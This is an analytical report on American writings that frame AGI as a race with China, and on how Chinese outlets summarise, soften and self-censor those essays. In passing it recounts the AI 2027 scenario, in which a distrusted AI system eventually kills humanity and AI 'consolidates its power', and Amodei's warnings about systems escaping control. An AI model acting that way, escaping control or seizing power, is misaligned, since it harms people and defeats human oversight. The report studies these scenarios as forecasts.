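# How Chinese analysts read American AGI race writings, and whether those writings feed a race

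## What do the American writings on an AGI race say about China?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Since 2024, several American authors and one commission that advises the United States Congress have described the development of AGI or superintelligence as a race that the United States must win against China. These race writings are part of an American debate over export controls, military budgets and the regulation of AI companies, and are meant mainly for American readers. People in China read them too, as evidence of what Washington intends, and some Western critics fear that this could help bring about the race the writings describe.

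Five texts matter most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", and a month later a small group around Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, published the scenario "AI 2027". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. Only the Commission is an official body. The others wrote as private individuals, though several had advised or lobbied the government, and a reader abroad cannot easily tell how much influence each has in the United States.

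American writers define AGI somewhat differently. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Aschenbrenner means AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. He expects it as soon as 2027. The commissioners set a higher but less clear bar. Chinese documents use the term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which can mean either AGI or the weaker idea of general-purpose AI, so American readers of a Chinese plan may read more into the phrase than its drafters intended.

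### A China that has yet to wake up

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, begins with the military value of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead in superintelligence might even let the leading side find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and that if progress were fast enough, a lead of months might be enough.

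Everything he writes about China depends on that premise, because whether China could compete is an urgent question only if the prize is decisive. His argument concerns what China could do if it tried, and he grants that Chinese work looked unimpressive in mid-2024. Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American laboratories, some of them closely followed American open releases, and the recent breakthroughs had come from elsewhere.

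China could apparently make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimates that Huawei's version gave a half to a third of the performance for the money. He thinks this would hurt a Chinese effort but not cripple it, because making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. He regards electricity as the real bottleneck for the largest training clusters and thinks China has the edge there, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expects Western laboratories to be well ahead only on algorithms, with a lead that could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considers their security so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key methods, or copy a finished model and use it to automate AI research in China.

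Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner predicts a Chinese race effort rather than claiming that one was under way. The effort begins "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and he asks readers to "operate under the assumption" that it will come. He expects the same signals to prompt both the American and Chinese governments to act, including soaring AI revenue, ever larger computing clusters and a growing belief that AGI is close. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. The comparison is a fair warning against counting out a strong competitor, but Google's business already depended on AI, and the analogy leaves open whether the Party would draw the same conclusion from the same news. Intelligence analysts call this kind of inference, which assumes that another government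 has the same reasoning and goals as one's own, mirror-imaging.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, then sets out its record, including the deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. That record gives strong reasons to fear what the Party would do with superintelligence, but it is hardly evidence on whether the Party is trying to build it.

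In the essay, Aschenbrenner also recommends securing American laboratories against espionage, building the largest clusters on American soil, and having AI companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. He thinks an early treaty with China is unrealistic, because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead within months. He hopes for an American lead of about two years, because a two-month lead would leave no time to slow down for safety at the critical moment. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer Beijing a deal. It would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in return for American-led rules against its spread. He does not discuss at length how China would see such an offer.

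"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, trails because it has too few chips. China's awakening comes in mid-2026, when its leader, who had avoided an all-out push, commits to one and brings the country's AI researchers into a single state-backed effort. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The story then splits into two endings. In one, American decision-makers press on with a system they have reason to distrust, largely because they fear DeepCent, and the AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, they slow down, rebuild the system to be safer, and keep enough of a lead to make a deal with China.

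AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, not as advice. Supplementary studies of computing power, security and other topics support its numbers, so critics can examine their basis. The Chinese leader's decision has no comparable support and is a guess at how a government would respond to American progress. Unlike Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, however, AI 2027 dates that decision to mid-2026, which has now passed, so anyone can compare the story with what Beijing did. Both texts place the Chinese race in the future and make it a reaction to events in America, though a reader who knows only their most alarming lines would probably expect them to report a race already under way on both sides.

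### The Commission's recommendation and its evidence

A member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the claim in the present tense. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to monitor what trade and economic relations with China mean for national security. It holds hearings, receives briefings, some of them classified, and makes recommendations in a yearly report, but it cannot make policy or fund programmes. All twelve commissioners voted for the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which went to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November 2024. The report makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The first of those ten asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

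Under the commissioners' proposal, the executive branch would receive the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that obliges American suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of others. The commissioners said little about who would run the programme, what it would build or how anyone would control the result.

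The USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) documents a large Chinese effort in AI. It cites the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in 2024 to spread AI through the economy, an estimate that the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and military contracts for autonomous vehicles and intelligence systems. It also describes Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and similar state research programmes that followed. That history shows that Beijing can concentrate resources on one technical goal when it chooses.

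The same chapter, however, says the United States leads in most of the building blocks of AI. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. The term AGI appears in the recommendation but not in the chapter's long discussion of chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses. The recommendation does not describe a Chinese AGI programme that the American one would be racing against.

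Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told the news agency Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched its 793 pages for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI, but he asked why so long a report left out solid evidence if the Commission had it. He compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

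The chapter supports him on the narrow point. He also caught several technical slips, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and to OpenAI as a model when it is a company. These are evidence about the drafters' expertise, not about Beijing. He argued that China's 2017 plan aimed at ordinary industrial growth, since its 2030 target for the AI industry (one trillion yuan) was close to current market forecasts. But the plan predates the boom in large language models by five years, so it is weak evidence, for either side, of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. His objection to the definition of AGI is stronger. The commissioners describe systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equals humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The definition therefore combines what this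 report calls AGI and superintelligence, and Congress could not use it to tell when the programme had succeeded.

Two commissioners explained their views to Axios, an American news outlet, in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its R1 model. Michael Kuiken said he had put the idea to his colleagues and told them to assume that China might surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Asked about the danger of losing control of such systems, he said there were risks along the way, but he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency while China surged ahead, and thought the DeepSeek news would help an administration that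 was considering tighter export controls.

Kuiken argues from precaution that if coming second would be a catastrophe, a country should start racing before it has proof that its rival has started. Governments often plan for rivals in this way, and this reasoning explains why the commissioners felt able to recommend the programme without evidence of a Chinese one. DeepSeek's success lends some support to his warning about surprise, although a good, cheap model from a private company does not show that the state has an AGI project. But precaution cannot justify Helberg's statement, which he presented as a fact about China. The argument also ignores the risk that, if Beijing is not racing, an American crash programme with a wartime name might persuade it to start.

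The pseudonymous writer Gwern pressed this point in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, a longtime advocate of Chinese science who had returned from meetings with investors, officials and researchers in China. By Hsu's account, there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one, partly because people there were confident they could catch up within a few years of an American breakthrough. This is a secondhand report of one person's impressions, from before DeepSeek released R1. Gwern also asked a question that doesn't depend on Hsu's account, which is what the United States would do with a one-year lead if it reached AGI first and a shocked Beijing then declared a national emergency. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to negotiate a deal from a position of strength, but the Commission's recommendation contains no answer.

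*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later study of Chinese open models by the Commission's own staff, uses more careful terms. It separates AGI from the "general AI" of Chinese documents, which Luong describes as broadly capable AI for developmental goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing. In her reading, China is betting on wide adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough model, though she leaves open whether Beijing prefers this course or has adapted to a shortage of chips. She still describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but for a different prize from the one the commissioners named sixteen months earlier.

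### Deterrence and denial

The best-known American objection to an AGI Manhattan Project from within the national security world is "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025. It was written by Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security; Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts; and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The paper argues that a state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to stop it, perhaps first with cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, with physical attacks. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It also recommends tight control of chips and model weights, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and more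 chip production in the United States, because American AI depends on factories in Taiwan.

The paper's argument assumes only that China could sabotage an American project and would not stand by while the United States acquired the power to dominate it, so it requires no evidence that Beijing is racing. This assumption is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, and more plausible. The paper also attributes to Beijing fears about American intentions that the Commission's report largely leaves out. But it shares the premise that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power, and a Chinese reader could take it either as an argument for restraint or as a warning that Americans had begun to discuss attacks on data centres.

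Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" is mainly a warning about the dangers of what he calls powerful AI, including systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, mass unemployment and tyranny. He discusses China mainly in connection with tyranny. The CCP is the government he worries about most, because it combines skill in AI with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance apparatus. He recommends that democracies deny it advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also warns that democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, could abuse the technology. His evidence concerns China's current government and capabilities, and what it could do with powerful AI. His argument doesn't depend on China having a state plan to reach AGI first.

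The essay carries particular weight because its author runs one of the leading laboratories and had argued along these lines before. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) he proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep key chips from its rivals. The alliance would then offer authoritarian countries the economic benefits of AI if they turned to liberal democracy, and confront them with a superior AI-equipped military if they did not. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon.

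### How the race idea reached Washington

The idea predates both the Commission's use of it in 2024 and Aschenbrenner's. The fullest account of its path, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, begins with the Chinese plan of 2017. American companies soon found the plan useful. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Sam Altman had gone further in 2017, according to the *New Yorker*. He told American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way and that OpenAI could match it only with billions in public money. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

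The idea gained official standing through the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition and called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who worked there and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, went on to the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. All three contributed to the work that led to the export controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT came out a month later, some Biden administration officials took from AI circles the beliefs that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027". So when Aschenbrenner's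 essay came out, some people in Washington's policy world already held its main premises.

Many of the people in this history had money at stake. Scale AI won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022, and the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund based on the thesis of his essay. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, most of it in energy, chips and data centres. A financial interest does not make a belief insincere, and Transformer acknowledges that some of these people are true believers. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

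In 2025 the new administration still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which gave the idea more authority than an essay or advisory commission could. Helberg, whose remark to Reuters had provoked Lovely, became an under secretary of state. But David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology and not on China's, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For these officials the race was mostly about who sells the world its chips and software, so a foreign reader who took the plan's opening line as the government's answer to Aschenbrenner would have misread it.

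## How do these writings reach readers in China, and what is left out?

Calvin Duff found in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) that the four best-known American essays on an AGI race are freely accessible in mainland China, and the "AI 2027" website loads there without a VPN. But most readers probably encounter the essays through Chinese-language summaries and translations by technology accounts, financial news sites and bloggers. These versions generally keep the forecasts about AI and drop much of what the Americans wrote about China.

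Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese before a posting to Hong Kong. As a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". He looked at how each source framed the essay and whether the source mentioned competition between the United States and China.

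*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), posted a year earlier on the forum LessWrong, is narrower but more detailed. It looks only at coverage of "AI 2027", mainly from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the report's release. It describes nine items one by one, found by searching news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and by using an AI research tool.

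Neither study covers the USCC's report to Congress, the text Chinese officials have the most reason to read as a sign of American policy. Chinese editors could treat the four private essays as technology news.

### Who carries the essays

Most of the coverage comes from commercial outlets. Duff rates AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two accounts on the messaging app WeChat, as the best of them. Both specialise in AI and have millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. Sina Finance, the investors' site Xueqiu, the *21st Century Business Herald* and the financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) also covered the essays at length.

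AI Era published an article on "AI 2027" within a day of its release, under a headline announcing a doomsday timeline, and an article on Amodei's essay the day after it came out. The second article calls Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he wants to cut China off from advanced chips.

Duff's figures for the four essays follow. He reports the share of articles that mention US-China competition separately for only two of the essays.

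| Essay | Published | Mainland articles | Estimated total readership | Articles mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | March 2025 | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not given |
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | January 2026 | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |
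| All four | | 61 | | 43% |

Duff thinks the rise over time reflects growing Chinese interest in advanced AI, perhaps helped by DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The kind of text also seems to matter. "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on deterrence between states, appeared only a month before "AI 2027", a story with dates and characters, but drew less than a third as many articles. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when Chinese outlets noticed the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Some readers of that coverage were probably more interested in him as an investor than as an advocate of American dominance.

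Duff counted 85% of the sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. He calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic, and some of his examples support this. One user of Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers who discuss where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. But a writer who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, doubt it or just want the traffic. Cutting the passages on China probably also raises the neutral share, because Chinese writers would be most likely to take sides on those.

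State-affiliated bodies took little part in spreading or discussing these writings. The only examples Duff found were pieces on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay in The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, and a state-backed think tank's discussion of "Superintelligence Strategy". The Paper's article on "AI 2027" came from AI Era and had already run on WeChat and Sina Finance. Its publication in The Paper shows that an editor thought it acceptable, but not what any official thought of it.

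### How many people read them

The two studies seem to differ on the size of the audience. The LessWrong study describes engagement as consistently low. One blog post had 24 views two weeks after it was posted, two videos had 105 and 844, and the only full Chinese translation found, attributed to Google's model Gemini 2.5, had 105. Duff estimates more than a million readers for the same text.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. The LessWrong study recorded views within days or weeks, and seven of its nine items came from individual bloggers and people posting videos. It had no readership figure for AI Era's article, which was probably the most widely read of the nine. Duff had another year of coverage and included the big WeChat accounts. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000.

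The LessWrong study also includes one large exception to its finding, a Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" with 155,480 views. Duff puts Zhihu threads on the scenario at nearly 200,000 views, so most of that audience seems to have arrived early. The study's finding and Duff's account can both be right, since the typical item had few readers and a handful of popular ones account for much of the total. Neither study shows how many of the people who opened a page read to the end. Even a million readers would be a specialist audience in a country of 1.4 billion people, though it may well include people who work at Chinese AI companies.

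The number of articles also overstates how many Chinese writers formed their own view of the text. Several of the early items say "AI 2027" has 76 pages, although it has 71, and pick out the same milestones. The LessWrong authors conclude that the writers were copying from one another. AI Era's headline gives the figure as 76, and a post on a small site called Yumiok repeats it and, like AI Era's timeline, leaves out China. Later versions could therefore have repeated one influential account's cut without their writers deciding to make it. Copying cannot explain everything, because the writers often linked to the English original and could have checked it.

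### What the cuts look like

AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" starts with the most expensive AI yet built, in late 2025, followed by automated programming in early 2026 and job losses late that year. An algorithmic breakthrough comes in March 2027, and by December an AI is consolidating its power. The timeline omits China's awakening to the AI race and the theft of the American model. These omissions change the argument, because the Americans in the scenario press on largely out of fear of their Chinese rival. Without that fear, the timeline describes a technology that improves by itself until people lose control of it.

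Other items in the LessWrong study kept a little more:

- A blogger on Tencent News, Liu Pangpang, left in the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule. He said nothing of the rivalry between the American and Chinese companies.
- A microblog account affiliated with Peking University noted that geopolitical pressure would make it hard to slow down, and left it there.
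- A video on Bilibili, a Chinese counterpart to YouTube, retold most of the early scenes involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government in 2030.

The LessWrong study also counts a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, which another Bilibili account cut from three hours to 46 minutes. The missing part includes a segment on the race with China, and the study treats this as a sign that the editor preferred to avoid politics. This is weak evidence, because the excerpt consists of the first four segments in their original order, and someone who had just stopped subtitling there would have left out the same material.

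Two writers did retell the sensitive parts of "AI 2027". Liu Wei, on his personal blog, described Chinese espionage and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers, calling China by the nickname "East Big" (东大). The blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from inside China, and the LessWrong authors wonder whether he lives abroad. A contributor to Juejin.cn covered the race, the theft and Taiwan in a post that had 24 views and whose title called "AI 2027" a science fiction article.

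Duff found the same habit across his larger sample. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition, and nearly all of those only in passing. His figures imply that about half of the articles on the two older essays mentioned it, so articles on Amodei's essay did so unusually rarely. Duff considers the competition a central theme of all four essays, which overstates its place in Amodei's, where it falls mainly under one of five categories of risk. An honest short summary of that essay could leave it out. But Amodei also accuses the Party by name, whereas the Chinese side of "AI 2027" is largely a fictional company, and that must make his essay harder to report in full.

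Some writers softened Amodei's words instead of removing them. A Chinese technology account, 硅星GenAI, mentioned the misuse of AI to seize power but did not name the government Amodei had in mind. A headhunting firm that translated the essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

Duff reports that the Wall Street News translation of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* was nearly complete and omitted only the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat. The company, also called Wallstreetcn, has an English version of the article, *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026), which is labelled "full translation" but omits much more. Amodei's essay ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The English version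 drops the CCP from this list but keeps the words "in order of severity", so democracies now come first. A reader would conclude that democratic governments worry Amodei most, although the next lines still compare them to an immune system against autocracy.

The same section is missing a sentence about TikTok as Party propaganda, a warning about a global totalitarian dictatorship, and an entire item on AI surveillance, which ends with a comparison to the CCP. After the cuts, a later item still refers to three strategies for seizing power, but only two come before it.

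More of Amodei's recommendations remain in translation. The translation keeps his argument that blocking chip sales would be simple and effective, but no longer names the CCP as the buyer to refuse. A few lines later, it keeps his claims that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that there is no reason to help its AI industry during the critical period. It also keeps two references to defending Taiwan and a proposal that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken authoritarian governments from within.

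The English version seems to have been translated back from the Chinese, since it calls the essay "The Puberty of Technology" and gives Amodei's earlier "Machines of Loving Grace" two different titles. Its exact wording is therefore weak evidence, and some passages could have been cut during translation into English. But most of the missing passages name the Party, and Duff found the most important omission when he read the Chinese coverage himself. If the Chinese text matches, the editors removed the accusation against the Party but kept most of the policy Amodei wants to direct against China, so their readers could still learn that the head of a leading American AI company wants to hold the country back.

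### What readers said when they had the whole text

The Zhihu thread, which had at least 36 answers, differs from the news coverage. According to the LessWrong post, the contributors probably worked from the English text, since almost nobody had opened the Chinese translation. Some also referred to Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

The most frequent complaint was that the scenario was hostile to China. One user asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by the user's figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. Hu Yiming placed the forecast in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" that he associated with OpenAI circles. He accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard it is to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He also objected to its treatment of China, especially on semiconductor controls, and warned against developing AGI behind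 closed doors.

Two others, Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, dismissed the scenario as half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. The suspicion was reasonable to raise, because American companies had often used the Chinese threat to win money or lighter regulation, but they offered no evidence about Kokotajlo's motives. Another user took the forecast more seriously because some of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

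A few contributors to the Zhihu thread wanted Beijing to take a harder line towards the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". These comments are the closest either study comes to showing a Chinese reader becoming more hawkish after reading an American race text, but they are weak evidence. Zhihu contributors are self-selected, and some may have held these opinions before reading "AI 2027". The LessWrong study also mentions no one in the thread calling for China to start its own race to AGI.

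The scenario's portrayal of China may also have put readers off. A commenter on the LessWrong study thought the scenario's repeated references to stolen model weights, the files that hold a trained model, would strike many Chinese people as more anti-China noise. The commenter said that since DeepSeek and the success of Chinese electric cars, people had come to believe China could innovate. On this view, a story in which Chinese laboratories built good models of their own would have been better received.

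### Who makes the cuts

The LessWrong authors think self-censorship is the most likely explanation. Writers in China know they can lose an account, or worse, over sensitive material, so they remove it before anyone asks. The pattern fits this reasonably well, since the frankest versions appeared on personal blogs and small channels, and some writers protected themselves by using a nickname for China or labeling the text science fiction.

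Duff agrees that individual writers and editors probably chose what to leave out, because the originals are freely available and some outlets did discuss China openly. A central instruction would presumably have produced more uniform results than mention rates of 60% for one essay and 18% for another. He adds that editors may also be serving readers who care more about new technology than geopolitics, which he thinks helps explain the weak response to "Superintelligence Strategy".

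Self-censorship explains the changes to wording better than audience taste does. Taste may well determine which essays get covered and how much space a summary gives to China, and it may explain some of the shorter summaries. But it doesn't explain well why paragraphs are missing from a supposedly full translation, or why the CCP became "large state entities", since an editor trying to keep readers interested has no need to rewrite a name. The Zhihu thread is further evidence against taste as the explanation, because it was the most viewed item for which the LessWrong study gives a figure, and its contributors repeatedly discussed the treatment of China.

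Officials may still have ordered omissions in particular cases. The LessWrong post raises this possibility for the AI Era article because The Paper and Sina Finance both ran it without the Chinese parts of the timeline, but it draws no conclusion from one example. The state does intervene in other discussions of AI. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, in The New York Times, reports that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as an engine of growth. It also reports that posts about self-driving car crashes were censored and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

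Those are complaints about life in China that could bring people onto the streets, which an essay about what American laboratories may do in 2027 is much less likely to do. This fits the LessWrong authors' view that Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people. The state can still influence how an essay is published without issuing an order about it, because an editor who has seen other accounts disappear can work out what to cut.

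### Can censorship show what Beijing thinks?

The LessWrong post proposes using these patterns as evidence about the Chinese government. If the leadership came to see AGI as a critical matter of national security, the post argues, outsiders might see the authorities block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a geopolitical contest. The authorities might also control domestic discussion more tightly, so that the acceptable accounts grew more alike, and issue official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions. The post adds that continued free circulation might suggest that AGI had not yet become a security priority.

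Duff's study allows a rough test thirteen months later, though he did not design it as one. In May 2026 the essays were still open to mainland readers, coverage still varied between outlets, and he saw no coherent state-led account of transformative AI. By the proposal's standard, little had changed just before the date when "AI 2027" has China wake up.

That result deserves little weight, because the censors may have had other reasons to leave the essays alone. The LessWrong authors suggest that few people were reading "AI 2027". If that is why the censors didn't block it, we can't infer from that how the leadership ranks AGI. One commenter on the study noted that the Chinese firewall uses a blacklist and often takes months to add even popular new sites, so it may never add an obscure one. Another thought that the censors might distinguish prediction from advocacy, and that the Party has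 an interest in understanding a danger that would threaten China too. On that view, a government could worry a great deal about AGI and still let people read about it.

The third sign is too broad. In August 2025, Beijing published a plan to spread AI through more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027. The plan discusses AI's benefits at length and is an official message about AI ambitions, but it concerns the wide use of AI and is not by itself evidence of a race to superintelligence.

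The proposal is more useful for detecting a change than for interpreting silence. If the authorities suddenly blocked essays that had been open for two years, or if every large outlet began making the same cuts in the same week, an outsider could reasonably infer that someone in authority had taken an interest, but would still have to find out whether the concern was AGI, relations with Washington or the insult to the Party.

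Online coverage also doesn't show what officials have read. Duff points to research by Matt Sheehan on Chinese AI regulation, which describes how academics, journalists and company researchers take in foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. Articles by AI Era or Synced could reach policymakers this way. However, neither study traces any of the articles to an official, and ideas that reach AI regulators may not influence decisions about national security. One commenter on the LessWrong study observed that public coverage would look the same whether the leadership was ignoring AGI or discussing it in private.

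Officials also don't have to depend on the edited versions. Those with good English, or with staff who can translate, can read Amodei's original, which lists the CCP as the first threat, and Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal on American terms. The cuts mainly affect people who rely on Chinese summaries, who are the readers least likely to have a say in how Beijing responds.

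## How do Chinese commentators answer the call for an AI Manhattan Project?

Chinese scholars have written about the Genesis Mission, an American government programme of November 2025 that applies AI to scientific research, and some of them compare it to the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked Congress for a Manhattan-style programme to reach AGI, but Chinese replies to that request are much harder to find. The most relevant Chinese argument comes from Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who think it is a mistake to compare AI with nuclear technology. But they were writing about arms control and mention neither the Commission nor the Manhattan Project.

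### Few replies to the Commission

Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported the recommendation for Reuters on the day it came out and noted that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategies. Chinese editors could easily have picked up the story, but simple web searches in Chinese for the recommendation and for 曼哈顿计划 (the Manhattan Project) turn up no news item, foreign ministry statement or analysis about it.

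This silence proves very little. Such searches don't cover the archives of Chinese news organisations or the ministry's own transcripts, and they can miss articles on WeChat, where much Chinese commentary on AI appears. Ministry spokespeople often comment on a foreign report only when a journalist asks about it, so a reply might be two sentences in a long briefing. Officials may also have discussed the recommendation in private. Analysts who saw it had a good reason not to write about it, since the Commission can only advise Congress.

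Chinese specialists on American AI policy seem to work mainly from more authoritative documents. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A New Stage in the China-US AI Contest under Trump 2.0"), rely largely on executive orders, defence budgets, export controls and officials' speeches. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), mention Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He appears only in a passage on the revolving door between companies and government, as a former executive of the software company Palantir whom Trump chose as an under secretary of state.

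The Chinese text that comes closest to describing an American state push for AGI is about Stargate, not the proposed Manhattan Project. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Three months later, Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国 AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and Lessons of the American Stargate Project for China's AI Development"), described it as an effort to combine government, companies and research institutes, speed up AGI development and consolidate American technological dominance. Li and Yang work at a policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and their article came out of a national science planning project that the science ministry commissioned.

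Within months of the Commission's report, people close to Chinese science planning were discussing an American drive for AGI, though they were responding to a company's announcement. Li and Yang exaggerate the state's part in Stargate. Cai and Wang acknowledge that technology companies are the main participants, while the government helps with land permits, energy and diplomacy. Li and Yang expect the project to bring a tighter technology blockade, fiercer competition in foreign markets and a fight over skilled people. They recommend more research funding, progress on core technologies, wider use of AI in industry, better training and a larger Chinese role in international rules. A Chinese planner could have recommended most of this without Stargate, and it falls well short of a crash programme to reach AGI first.

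### Three readings of the Genesis Mission

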